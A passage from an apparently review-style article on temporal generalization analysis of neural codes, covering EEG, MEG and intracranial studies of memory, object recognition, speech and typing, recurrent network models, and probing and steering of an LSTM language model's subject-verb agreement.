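The evidence is stronger for alpha power than for voltage. Decoders trained and tested on voltage at the same time point found no significant information between about 0.7 and 2.8 seconds. In the last 600 milliseconds of the delay, the data were 3 times as likely if voltage carried the orientation as if it did not, compared with 21 times for alpha power. When scores on the diagonal are near chance, off-diagonal scores can hardly be significantly lower, which makes a code look less dynamic. The better evidence for stability is that decoders trained at one time worked at others.

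Filtering explains some of the transfer in alpha power, but probably not all of it. Power in a band 4 hertz wide can't change much in less than about a quarter of a second, so filtering alone should let decoders transfer over that interval, but the stable period lasted much longer.

The grating tested second became hard to decode by the end of the long delay, yet people still judged it correctly 79% of the time. Weng and colleagues suggest that changes in synapses may have stored it. But there was only weak evidence that the information was missing from the EEG. The data were about twice as likely if the information was absent from the voltage as if it was present, and the ratio for alpha power was slightly lower. The information may have been present in a form too weak for these decoders to detect, or in brain areas that EEG does not pick up well.

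### Recognizing objects and their meaning

In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026) studied how the brain recognizes an object whichever way up it is. The researchers recorded EEG while sixteen people watched rapid streams of 60 objects, each shown in eight rotations. They trained some decoders to identify the objects from one rotation and tested them on new trials with the same rotation. They trained others on seven rotations and tested them on the eighth.

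Both kinds of decoder began to work less than 100 milliseconds after an object appeared. When pictures were shown at five per second, accuracy peaked at about 116 milliseconds for objects at the same rotation as in training and at about 192 milliseconds for objects at a new rotation. The early activity therefore depended more on the particular image, and the later activity more on the object regardless of its rotation.

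Decoders did not transfer between the two peaks, which suggests that the code changed. But decoders trained at the first peak worked to some extent between about 350 and 500 milliseconds, so part of the early pattern may have returned. The pictures came in random order, so later pictures in the stream can't have carried much information about the earlier one.

The failure to transfer between the peaks could also be an undetected reversal. King and colleagues found a reversal over almost the same interval with sounds. With 60 objects, guessing gives 1.67% accuracy, so even a decoder that was always wrong would score only 1.67 percentage points below chance. The statistical analysis tested only for scores above chance. It also ignored small effects, so it is evidence against substantial transfer but not against weak transfer.

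Moerel and colleagues also trained decoders on streams with five pictures a second and tested them on streams with 20, and vice versa. The decoders transferred best at matching times, so the faster stream did not speed up or delay the main stages of processing. But the late peak was no longer obvious at 20 pictures a second. Information about a picture remained decodable after the next ones had reached the visual cortex, so the brain has to keep successive pictures apart, as it does with successive items in speech and typing.

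*All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* describes recordings from 18 epilepsy patients with electrodes placed on the surface of the brain to prepare for surgery. The patients named drawings of 50 animals and 50 non-living things, and decoders learned to distinguish the two categories using activity in and around the lower front part of the temporal lobe.

The gradual slowing of change that a previous study had found in the voltage also appeared in the power of brain waves between 4 and 200 hertz taken together. Analyzed separately, frequencies below 30 hertz showed some signs of a changing code. Above 30 hertz, and especially above 60, decoders trained late in the trial worked well at all earlier times back to the first decodable moment, but decoders trained early gradually stopped working at later times.

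Blurring alone does not explain the contrast. The analysis window is 1.25 seconds long for 4-hertz waves and 75 milliseconds for 200-hertz waves, so blurring should have made the low-frequency code look more stable.

The one-sided transfer at high frequencies may instead come from how the decoders choose electrodes. The training method sets most weights to zero, so it tends to pick the electrodes with the strongest signal at the training time. Suppose electrode A separates the categories by two standard deviations of the noise early on but not at all later, while electrode B separates them by one standard deviation throughout. The table shows the predicted AUCs for a decoder that uses only the best electrode and for one that weights both optimally.

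| Trained and tested | Best electrode only | Both electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Early, early | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Early, late | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Late, early | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Late, late | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The early decoder that uses only electrode A falls to chance later, even though electrode B still carries the information in the same form. Using both electrodes would reveal part of this stable signal.

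The study also reports that the relation between activity and category changed direction over time. At 600 milliseconds, higher voltage at the front of the temporal lobe favoured "non-living", and at 800 milliseconds it favoured "animal". This is weaker evidence for a reversal than a below-chance score, because the direction is inferred from the decoders' weights, which can change sign when only the noise changes.

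### What signals from outside the head can show

The skull and scalp block most activity above 60 hertz, so EEG and MEG miss the steadier signals that the electrodes recorded and may therefore make the brain's code look less stable than it is. Both methods also mix signals from many sources, which makes changes in the code hard to interpret.

When EEG decoders trained at different times work at their own times but not at each other's, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* takes this as a sign that different groups of neurons were active. But different groups need not mean a new brain area, or even a new code within any one area. Suppose two areas produce sensor patterns at right angles to each other, and each area keeps the same code throughout. At first the signal from the first area is twice as strong as that from the second, and later it is half as strong. The cosine between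 the overall coding directions at the two times is then (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8, so transfer gets worse even though neither area has changed its code.

King and colleagues interpret the diagonal band for unexpected sounds as a series of brain areas becoming active in turn. But it could also come from areas whose responses fade at different rates, or from different groups of neurons becoming active in turn within one area.

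The pattern at the sensors can also stay stable while activity in the brain changes. Neighbouring neurons that point in the same direction produce almost the same magnetic field outside the head. If one group passes information to another nearby, the sensors may register hardly any change, and the matrix will show a square. A decoder trained on recordings from the individual neurons would fail as soon as the second group carried the information instead.

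King and Dehaene suggest estimating where in the brain the signals came from and then decoding each region separately. This can reduce the mixing of signals, but the estimates depend on strong assumptions about the sources. fMRI can locate a change more directly. Li and Curtis, for example, used it to trace a change to different parts of V1. But voxels also mix signals, because each contains many neurons. If half of the neurons in a voxel swapped preferences with the other half, the voxel's blood signal could stay the same.

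## Speech and typing: keeping successive items apart

Most of the experiments described so far presented one item and then gave the brain time to process it, but speech sounds follow one another without such gaps. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* (Gwilliams, King and colleagues, 2022) reports MEG recordings from 21 people listening to stories. The phonemes, or individual speech sounds, lasted 78 milliseconds on average, but properties of each one remained decodable from the brain's response for about 300 milliseconds, so the responses to three or four successive sounds overlap at any moment.

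If the brain encoded all these sounds with the same stable code, their contributions would add up and the listener could lose track of which sound came when. Gwilliams and colleagues propose that a dynamic code prevents this.

### Three sounds in one population

Suppose a group of neurons represents voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate) along a single direction. A voiced sound adds 1 to the activity along that direction, and a voiceless sound subtracts 1. In "cab", the first sound is voiceless and the other two are voiced, so if the responses to all three persist, the total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The sounds of "back" give the same total, so you can't tell from the total which sound was voiceless. If voicing were random from sound to sound, a decoder of any one sound's voicing would have an AUC of only 0.81, even without noise.

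Now suppose each sound's code moves to a new direction every 80 milliseconds, and a new sound arrives at the same rate. For "cab", the three directions hold the following sounds.

| Time since the word began | Direction A | Direction B | Direction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 ms | k | | |
| 80–160 ms | a | k | |
| 160–240 ms | b | a | k |
| 240–320 ms | | b | a |

In the third row, the activity along A, B and C is (1, 1, −1). For "back" it is (−1, 1, 1), so the activity now differs between the two words. A readout with weights on A always gets the newest sound, and one with weights on C gets the sound from two steps earlier. Every sound moves through A, B and C in that order, so the same readouts work anywhere in a word, and a sound's current direction also indicates its age.

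A decoder trained on A works for 80 milliseconds and then fails, because the sound's representation has moved to B. Decoders trained and tested at the same time point work for 240 milliseconds. The temporal generalization matrix should therefore contain a long diagonal band about as wide as the interval between sounds.

Two sounds can be read out separately even if their directions aren't at right angles. If the directions are separated by an angle *θ*, weights that completely cancel one sound still keep a fraction sin *θ* of the other's signal, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees. Overlap between the patterns makes the readout noisier, but it becomes impossible only if the directions are identical or exactly opposite.

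### Listening to stories

Each participant in the MEG study heard about 50,000 phonemes over two hours. Gwilliams and colleagues first estimated how loudness and pitch affected the MEG signal and subtracted those effects, so that decoders could not rely on either. They then decoded 14 phonetic features, such as whether a sound is voiced or nasal. Accuracy was only 51–52%, with chance at 50%, but the large number of phonemes made the result highly reliable.

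The matrix matched the prediction. Phonetic features were decodable for about 300 milliseconds, but a decoder trained at one moment worked for only about 80 milliseconds. Decoders worked for 56 milliseconds less on the shortest quarter of phonemes, which averaged 45 milliseconds, than on the longest quarter, which averaged 135 milliseconds, so the code may change faster when sounds arrive faster.

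The brain might instead have kept the sounds apart by using a different code for each position in a word. To test this, Gwilliams and colleagues trained decoders on the first phonemes of words and tested them on phonemes in other positions. The decoders still worked, which would not happen if the code were purely position-specific. But they explained at most 23–37% of the explainable variance in other positions, compared with 71% for first phonemes. The brain may therefore also use some position-specific coding, although first phonemes may resemble each other in other ways.

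They also measured how often a single decoder picked up two different phonemes at the same moment. This happened in 7.3% of the matrix cells with significant decoding. The same analysis of the sound's spectrogram, which shows its energy at each frequency over time, gave 92.5%. The spectrogram's matrix showed a square pattern, so the brain had not simply copied a changing code from the sound.

The 7.3% probably understates how much neighbouring sounds share, because a cell counted as significant only if its AUC exceeded about 0.507. When signals are this weak, an off-diagonal AUC's distance from 0.5 is roughly the diagonal AUC's distance from 0.5 multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two coding directions. If the diagonal AUC is 0.515, two patterns 65 degrees apart would give an off-diagonal AUC of 0.506 and count as entirely separate. But weak signals are unlikely to explain the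 whole contrast with the spectrogram, because the spectrogram's overlap remained similar in simulations with different amounts of noise.

Gwilliams and colleagues also decoded how much time had passed since a phoneme began, with a correlation of 0.87 between the true and decoded times. They take this as evidence that the code marks each sound with the time since it began. But if every phoneme evokes the same average sequence of activity, a decoder can read elapsed time from that sequence even if the direction that distinguishes one phoneme from another never changes. The narrow band is better evidence that the code for the sounds themselves changes over time.

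*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to words and sentences in the same experiment. Phonetic features at the end of a word were decodable for 184 milliseconds, and each decoder worked for 64 milliseconds. The corresponding times were 752 and 384 milliseconds for the form of the word, 536 and 224 for its grammatical properties, and 1,392 and 720 for syntactic operations, such as completing a phrase. More abstract properties generally changed more slowly, though word form changed more slowly than grammatical properties.

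Slow change in the language itself could produce slow change in the matrix. A word's depth in the structure of a sentence is often similar to the next word's, so a decoder may seem to transfer when it is actually decoding the next word's depth. Gwilliams and colleagues checked for this by simulating brief brain responses to the features in their stories. For a group of features they call "syntactic state", which includes depth, the simulated responses seemed to last much longer than they did, so the researchers advise caution about that group. The other features did not show the problem.

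### Typing from memory

Typing requires people to plan several letters ahead. In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) recorded MEG or EEG from 35 skilled typists. The typists read a Spanish sentence, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory without seeing the letters on the screen.

A key press lasted 103 milliseconds on average, but the letter could be decoded from MEG between 480 milliseconds before the press and 640 milliseconds after the release. For the first letter of a word, accuracy peaked at 8.1 percentage points above chance with MEG and 1.6 with EEG. Up to five successive letters could be decoded from MEG at the same moment.

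The matrix for letters was again diagonal. Letters were decodable for 1.1 seconds, but a decoder trained at the moment of the key press worked for only 280 milliseconds. Larger units were decodable for longer, and their codes changed more slowly. Syllables were decodable for 1.4 seconds, and their decoder worked for 320 milliseconds. For words, the figures were 2.8 seconds and 360 milliseconds. To represent context, Zhang and colleagues used the internal activations of the language model GPT-2 after it had processed the sentence up to the current word. Context was decodable for 3 seconds, and its decoder worked for 780 milliseconds. Successive words share most of their preceding text, so some of this longer decoder duration may come from the similarity of their contexts.

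Zhang and colleagues also computed a "shifted" matrix. They trained decoders on the current letter but scored them on whether they identified the preceding or following letter. The high scores formed parallel diagonal bands, one for each letter. Decoders trained at different latencies therefore identified different letters at the same moment, as in the A, B and C example above.

These parallel bands follow almost directly from the ordinary matrix. If a typist pressed the previous key 150 milliseconds earlier, activity 100 milliseconds after the current press is also activity 250 milliseconds after the previous one. A decoder trained at 250 milliseconds should therefore identify the previous letter from this activity. Scoring decoders on a neighbouring letter shifts the original band by the interval between keys, with some blur because typing speed varies. A stable code would produce squares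 shifted in the same way. Separation between successive letters depends on how wide the bands are compared with the distance between them.

It is also unclear whether the decoders detected letters as units of language. Skilled typists usually press a given key with the same finger, so a decoder could instead track the preparation, execution and after-effects of that finger's movement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the decoders detected letters or keyboard movements.

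### Three levels of speech in a few millimetres

A diagonal band in MEG may only mean that information passes from one brain area to the next. Recordings from electrodes inside a small piece of cortex can show whether the code also changes within it.

Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, analysed recordings from two patients who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Each patient had four arrays of 64 electrodes in areas involved in speech, and each array covered a square 3.2 millimetres wide. Six of the eight arrays were in the motor cortex and two were in Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with language production. Together, the patients attempted to speak about 20,400 sentences, sometimes by mouthing the words.

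The temporal generalization matrices were diagonal for all eight arrays. A decoder trained on activity one second before the onset of a phoneme, syllable or word failed one second after onset, although the item could still be decoded then. A dynamic code can therefore occur within a few millimetres of cortex, without information travelling between distant areas.

Information about phonemes, syllables and words also overlapped in space. When Gadonneix and colleagues picked the ten best electrodes in each array, an average of 9.3 carried information about all three. But the same neurons may not represent all three separately. A word determines its sounds, so activity related only to the sound *b* also helps to identify "ball". The researchers reply that word information appeared before phonetic information, which suggests that the brain retrieves the word before preparing its sounds.

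The next table shows how long each decoder worked and how long the unit it decoded lasted. The studies measured these durations in different ways, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

| Task and unit | Average length of unit | Time over which one decoder worked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening, phonemes | 78 ms | 80 ms | 1.0 |
| Typing, letters | 103 ms (key press) | 280 ms | 2.7 |
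| Typing, syllables | 297 ms | 320 ms | 1.1 |
| Typing, words | 799 ms | 360 ms | 0.5 |
| Attempted speech, phonemes | 326 ms | 1,030 ms | 3.2 |
| Attempted speech, syllables | 518 ms | 1,640 ms | 3.2 |
| Attempted speech, words | 618 ms | 2,450 ms | 4.0 |

In attempted speech, a decoder kept working for the time it took to produce three or four units. Neighbouring phonemes must therefore have had partly similar patterns, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that they occupied separate subspaces. Timing errors may account for some of this duration, because they blur a matrix as jitter does. The patients' speech was unintelligible, so Gadonneix and colleagues used a neural network that decodes speech from brain activity to estimate when each phoneme occurred.

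The widths do support the claim that the code for larger units changes more slowly. Gadonneix and colleagues also infer speed from the angle of the high-scoring region, which was 35 degrees for phonemes, 43 for syllables and 45 for words. Gwilliams and colleagues had used such angles to compare short and long phonemes, with decoders trained on phonemes of all lengths. In that design, a process that runs faster than it did in the training data gives an angle below 45 degrees. But when the training and test data contain the same mix of units, the best match is at 45 degrees whatever the speed, so a different angle more likely means that the high-scoring region is lopsided.

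### Does the moving code prevent interference?

The matrices show that several items are decodable at once and that a decoder trained at one latency works less well at others, but they don't show that people would confuse the items if the code were stable.

Gwilliams and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. They gave successive words alternating values of +1 and −1, and each word produced a response lasting about as long as an average word. With a stable code, a decoder could recover the values when two seconds of silence separated the words, but not at the pace of the real stories, because the opposite responses cancelled out. The decoder worked again when each word instead produced a sequence of responses at different sensors.

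The simulation shows that a moving code can prevent interference, but it uses the worst case, in which every word has the opposite value to the one before. With random values, a stable code would blur the words together without completely cancelling them. Any other code that gave neighbouring words sufficiently different patterns, such as a separate one for each position, would also work. The simulation therefore can't show that the brain changes its code to prevent interference.

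Overlap between items can also narrow the measured band. Neighbouring sounds act as noise for a decoder trained on one sound, and the best weights avoid noisy directions. Suppose voiced and voiceless sounds are two standard deviations apart, and the directions for the current and preceding sounds have a cosine of 0.5. The best weights for the current sound then have a cosine of only 0.28 with the preceding sound's direction. The current sound will move to that direction next, so the decoder transfers worse than the cosine of 0.5 would suggest. The effect is negligible in the MEG study of phonemes because each sound adds little to the signal, but it could matter for recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

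A more general problem is that neighbouring sounds and words are not independent. For example, vowels and consonants tend to alternate. Suppose the brain represented only the current sound, in a completely stable code, and 80% of sounds were followed by one of the opposite kind. A decoder trained to identify a sound from activity during the next one would learn to treat vowel activity as evidence that the earlier sound was a consonant. If vowel and consonant activity differed by two standard deviations, the matrix would contain these AUCs.

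| Decoder trained during | Tested during the sound itself | Tested during the next sound |
|---|---|---|
| The sound itself | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| The next sound | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The brain has not kept information about the sound after it ended, although the diagonal suggests it has, and the code has not reversed, although the other cells suggest this. Alternation is unlikely to explain the diagonal band in the MEG study, because the spectrogram contains the same sequence of sounds and its matrix showed a square pattern. But correlations between neighbouring sounds may explain part of the 300 milliseconds over which sounds were decodable. Phonetic features were also decodable from the spectrogram until 280 milliseconds after a phoneme began, long after an average phoneme had ended. Speakers also blend adjacent sounds, which would have a similar effect.

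Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found the same problem with words. Earlier researchers had used embeddings, which are numerical representations of words, to predict brain activity before each word began, and took this as a sign that the brain was anticipating the word. Schönmann and colleagues replicated the effect with MEG. They then showed that a word's embedding also predicts the acoustics of the speech before it, although a sound recording can't anticipate anything. "Tree" often follows "pine", so knowing the later word helps predict the earlier one. The effect remained after they removed repeated word pairs, and after they removed from each embedding everything that the preceding word could predict. They argue that decoders can exploit the same correlations.

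The sentences can be unbalanced too. In the study by Gadonneix and colleagues, more than 18% of the second patient's sentences began with "I", and first words were much easier to decode than last words. A first word can be a previous word but never a next word, so previous words looked more decodable than next words. Without a correction, the memory of past words could appear stronger than the plan for future ones. Activity related to starting a sentence could also help a decoder guess "I" without representing the word.

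An independent group nevertheless found a diagonal pattern for words in other recordings. In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) used MEG recordings from three people who listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, and recordings from electrodes on or in the brains of nine patients who listened to a podcast. They removed the influence of the eight preceding words from each word's embedding and trained models to predict brain activity from what remained. Models trained on one moment still worked mainly at nearby moments. Schönmann and colleagues found that such corrections are incomplete. Even so, simple similarity between neighbouring embeddings can't explain the pattern.

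Models trained on brain activity from about 300 milliseconds after a word began predicted activity before the word only in a narrow window. Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the brain does not activate upcoming words in advance. A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* replied that this result rules out only early activation of the same code, since the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it has heard.

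Errors would provide a better test of whether people rely on the moving code. If the code keeps items in order, the patterns for two neighbouring letters should be unusually similar, or in the wrong order, just before a typist swaps them. Zhang and colleagues excluded mistyped letters, so their analysis can't test this. The listeners in the MEG study answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, which leaves few errors to analyse. Stimulating the brain would be a more direct test. Pushing activity along the direction that holds the previous sound should change what a person reports about that sound but not about the current one.

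### The comparison with positional encoding

All three groups who studied speech and typing compare the moving code to positional encoding, the method transformers use to keep track of word order. The comparison fits some versions of positional encoding better than others.

The original transformer adds a position vector, made of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, to each token's vector. Gwilliams and colleagues liken these frequencies to the different speeds at which the brain's codes for sounds, words and phrases change. But adding the same position vector to "cat" and "dog" leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a decoder trained to tell them apart at one position would work equally well at another, at least before the first layer changes the vectors. In this respect the input has a stable code, with position stored separately.

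Many newer models use rotary position embedding, which is closer to a moving code. It splits certain vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. Suppose three pairs carry equal signals and rotate by 90, 45 and 20 degrees per token. The cosine between the coding directions is 0.55 for adjacent tokens and between −0.08 and 0.06 for tokens two to four positions apart. A decoder trained at one position would transfer partly to the next and hardly at all beyond it, producing a diagonal band.

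Even so, a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so it does not face the problem that the moving code is supposed to solve, which is that the brain holds several sounds in the same neurons at once. Rotary embedding also affects only how strongly each position draws on the others, and does not rotate the content that passes between them. Researchers do not know whether the brain's code rotates in any regular way, and Gwilliams and colleagues leave open whether its successive directions are at right angles.

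Networks trained on recorded speech may be a closer parallel. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) describes models in which the vector for a single moment contains the previous, current and next sounds in orthogonal subspaces. Like the neurons in the "cab" example, these models have to hold several sounds in one set of activations.

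## Recurrent networks: which mechanisms produce which matrices

In a recurrent network, units send signals back to one another, so activity can continue after a stimulus ends. Because researchers know every connection in a network they build, they can compare its temporal generalization matrix with the mechanism that produced it, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Attractors and chains

The classic models of working memory are attractor networks. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after small disturbances, and in these models each remembered item has its own attractor. The stimulus usually pushes the network straight towards the matching attractor. The difference in activity between two items then keeps the same direction from the start, so the matrix shows a square pattern.

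*Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this in simulations. Each network stored one of six locations and had 50 neurons, with equally strong connections in both directions between each pair. An optimisation procedure chose the starting activity that made the location easiest to decode at the end of the delay. The best starting patterns closely resembled the final ones, and a decoder trained at any time in the delay also worked at every other time.

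In a feedforward chain, one group of neurons excites a second, which excites a third, and so on. If the groups' patterns are at right angles, the matrix is a diagonal band, as in the chain that King and Dehaene simulated.

Recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex often fit neither model. The code changes during the cue and early delay, which a simple attractor does not predict, and then becomes stable, which a chain does not predict.

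### A linear network with a stable subspace

In *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, Murray and colleagues looked for a mechanism that lets single neurons' activity change a good deal while the population keeps a stable code, as in their recordings. Three earlier models failed to reproduce those recordings. For example, Parthasarathy and colleagues note that some trained networks with chaotic activity had no stable subspace. Murray and colleagues therefore proposed a linear network.

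In a linear network, the activity at each step is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *W r*(*t*) + input,

where the matrix *W* contains the connection strengths. Certain patterns, called eigenvectors of *W*, keep their shape from one step to the next and are only multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 lasts indefinitely, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.8 shrinks to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. When Parthasarathy and colleagues rebuilt the model with 80 units, they set nine eigenvalues to 1 and chose the others at random between 0 and 1.

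The lasting patterns form the stable subspace. If a stimulus also drives the decaying patterns, most neurons' firing rates change during the delay, but the memory stays the same within the subspace. This produces the asymmetric matrix described earlier, in which decoders trained late in the delay work throughout it, but those trained early lose accuracy when tested later.

### What else arrives with a distractor

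Parthasarathy and colleagues used a bump attractor network to model their finding that the prefrontal code for a location changes after a distractor. Each of the network's 80 units excites its near neighbours and inhibits the rest. Input to ten neighbouring units starts a self-sustaining "bump" of activity, whose position stores the location.

A distractor with a fifth of the target's strength changed the code only when the researchers also gave a strong input to ten randomly chosen units during the distractor. This input, which was the same whatever location the network was storing, created new bumps of activity alongside the old one. Decoders trained on activity from before the distractor then did poorly after it. As in the monkeys, an optimisation algorithm could still find a stable subspace. The researchers suggest that the extra input might correspond to a general modulatory signal,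 preparation for a movement or the expectation of a reward.

An input that is the same for every location can change the code for location because the units respond nonlinearly. In this model, a unit with a total input *x* between 0 and 1 fires at a rate of *x*², and above 1 it fires at √(4*x* − 3). Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 for one location and 0.5 for another, so its rates are 1 and 0.25. Adding 2 to both inputs raises the rates to 3 and 2.65 and reduces the difference between them from 0.75 to 0.35. Units that don't receive the extra input keep their old differences, so the coding direction rotates.

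In the linear network, the extra input adds the same amount to a unit's rate for every location, so it cannot change the coding directions. Decoding accuracy still fell in this network too. The extra input acted like the drift described at the start, so a matrix of AUCs for pairs of locations would have shown no change.

Parthasarathy and colleagues preferred the bump attractor because many of the monkeys' neurons changed their preferences among locations after the distractor, and the linear network did not reproduce this change. But they expect the two models would behave alike if the linear network received two or more different extra inputs.

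The bump attractor model also predicts that the original bump should survive the distractor and that neurons should respond to a wider range of locations afterwards. The recordings confirmed both predictions. A task with two distractors could help identify the extra input. If every distractor triggers the same modulatory signal, the code should change after the first distractor but not the second. If the input reflects preparation for the movement, the code should change only after the second distractor, which comes just before the response.

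### The best way to load a memory

Stroud and colleagues instead argue that the early change results from loading the memory efficiently, because the best input for storing an item is nearly at right angles to the pattern that eventually stores it.

A network of two neurons shows why. Neuron 1 keeps its activity from one step to the next. Neuron 2 loses a fifth of its activity at each step, but it also excites neuron 1:

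*x*₁(*t* + 1) = *x*₁(*t*) + 0.6 *x*₂(*t*)

*x*₂(*t* + 1) = 0.8 *x*₂(*t*)

After a long delay, only neuron 1 is active, so the memory lies along its axis. If the stimulus adds 1 to neuron 1, the memory has a strength of 1. If it adds 1 to neuron 2 instead, neuron 1 receives 0.6, then 0.48, then 0.38 and so on, for a total of 3. An input at right angles to the memory's final direction therefore produces a memory three times as strong as an input of the same size along that direction. The input of length 1 that produces the strongest memory adds 0.32 to neuron 1 and 0.95 to neuron 2. This input is 72 degrees from the final direction and produces a memory with a strength of 3.16.

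Suppose two stimuli drive the network in opposite directions, so that the averages start one standard deviation apart. If the noise is independent and stays the same size, the AUCs are as follows.

| Input | Trained early, tested early | Trained late, tested late | Trained early, tested late | Trained late, tested early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neuron 2 only | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
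| Best mixture | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Input to neuron 1 produces the same square pattern as a simple attractor. Input to neuron 2 produces a dynamic code followed by a stable one. With the best mixture of the two inputs, a decoder trained early keeps its score because its small weight on neuron 1 picks up the amplified signal, but it scores well below a decoder trained late.

The indirect route takes time. With input to neuron 2, the activity of neuron 1 is 0.6 after one step and 1.08 after two, so direct input is better only if the memory has to be read almost at once. Indirect input also loses its advantage if all connections have to be symmetric, meaning equally strong in both directions. The best input is then the lasting pattern itself, which is why classic attractor models show so little early change. Connections in the cortex are unlikely to be symmetric. In large networks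 with random, asymmetric connections, Stroud and colleagues found that the best input is even closer to a right angle to the lasting pattern.

The two-neuron network also has a stable readout, the sum *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. If the stimulus adds 1 to neuron 2, this sum is 3 at the start, 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 after one step, and 3 at every later step. A fixed decoder with these weights has an AUC of 0.75 at every moment, including the first. The method of Murray and colleagues would not find this readout, because it selects the directions in which activity differs most during the delay, and here it would select neuron 1. So even if that method found no stable code during the cue, one could still exist.

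To test the theory, Stroud and colleagues analysed recordings of 438 and 625 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that remembered one of six locations. The matrix could not be used to tell the best input direction from a random one, because both gave much the same matrix in simulations. In a large network, a random direction, like the best one, is nearly at right angles to the final memory.

They therefore fitted a linear network to the first second of each monkey's average activity. From its connections they calculated which directions the network amplifies most and which last longest. Early activity overlapped strongly with the amplifying directions and only at chance level with the lasting ones, but later the overlap with the lasting directions was larger. A random input would have started at chance level for both. This is good evidence for efficient loading, though it depends on how well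 a linear model describes the cortex. The overlap with the amplifying directions also fell below chance later, which did not happen in their randomly connected networks.

Stroud and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks on the same task and varied only when they had to give the right answer. Networks that had to answer from the start of the cue produced a square. Those that had to answer only after the signal to respond produced mostly a diagonal band. In networks that had to have the answer available shortly before that signal, the code changed early and then became stable, as in the monkeys. All three groups used amplifying directions early in the trial. The shape of a matrix can therefore depend on when a task requires the information, even if the networks have the same architecture and store the same thing.

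### Singular and plural in a language model

The studies so far used networks to try to explain the brain, but Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used temporal generalization to study a language model for its own sake. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network common in language processing before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries information forward in two vectors, a hidden activation and a memory cell. The model had two layers of 650 units each.

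The researchers asked how the network keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. In "The keys on the table over there are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "table" is closer. Linguists call a misleading noun like "table" an agreement attractor, a term unrelated to attractor networks. The network counts as correct if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one decoder on activations from all the words in a sentence. Using the second layer's memory cell, the decoder identified whether the verb was singular or plural with 91% accuracy in sentences that the network got right and 65% in those it got wrong. Accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and lower in between. But the network usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the information throughout, and the researchers suspected that the format had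 changed.

Citing King and Dehaene, they therefore trained a separate decoder for each position and tested it at all the others. Every sentence had its subject at step 0, the misleading noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6. They made one matrix for the sentences the network got right and one for those it got wrong.

In the correct sentences, scores on the diagonal were high, dipping only slightly at the misleading noun. Decoders transferred well among steps 1 to 5, but poorly between these steps and either the subject or the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network uses a short-lived "surface" format at and around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" format that carries the number towards the verb. The decoder from step 4 worked best across the sentence. At that step, the hidden activation and the memory cell of the second layer represented the number in similar ways.

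The surface format may arise simply because the current word at steps 0 and 6 is itself singular or plural, so a decoder can rely on activity that the word has just evoked. The decoder may give little weight to the deep format, even if that format is already present. Poor transfer from the subject therefore doesn't show that the deep format appears only later.

In the incorrect sentences, scores were already lower at the first two steps, before the misleading noun. After that noun, at steps 4 and 5, they fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information, but a decoder without information should score at chance. More likely, the memory cell now held the number of the wrong noun in the usual format. The decoders would then correctly identify the number of "table" as singular but be scored as wrong, because the label was the number of "keys". Selecting only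 sentences in which the network gave the wrong verb a higher probability favours this result. Scores below chance can therefore come from the wrong content in an unchanged code, as well as from a reversal of the code.

Next, the researchers used decoders to change the network's behaviour, an early example of steering. They stopped the network just after the subject, applied decoders to the hidden activations and memory cells of both layers, and nudged the activations towards the correct answer. For a linear decoder with weights *w*, the usual rule for such a nudge is

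change in activation = 0.5 (*y* − *p*) *w*,

where *y* is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and *p* is the decoder's estimated probability of a plural. If the subject is plural and *p* is 0.3, the change is 0.35*w*. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the original ones. The nudge also made later decoders more accurate, including those for parts of the network the researchers had not edited. Information added at the subject must therefore have passed into the format the network used afterwards.

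This is evidence that the network uses the information the decoders detect, and a matrix alone can't provide such evidence. But the gain is smaller than the percentages suggest. The number of correct answers rose from 32 to 35 for the 41 ordinary sentences, and from 261 to 279 for the 369 nonsense sentences. The second increase is more convincing, though the nonsense sentences were variants of the same 41 sentences. The procedure also requires the right answer in advance, so it is more a test of the mechanism than a way to improve the model.

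### A speech model with a moving code

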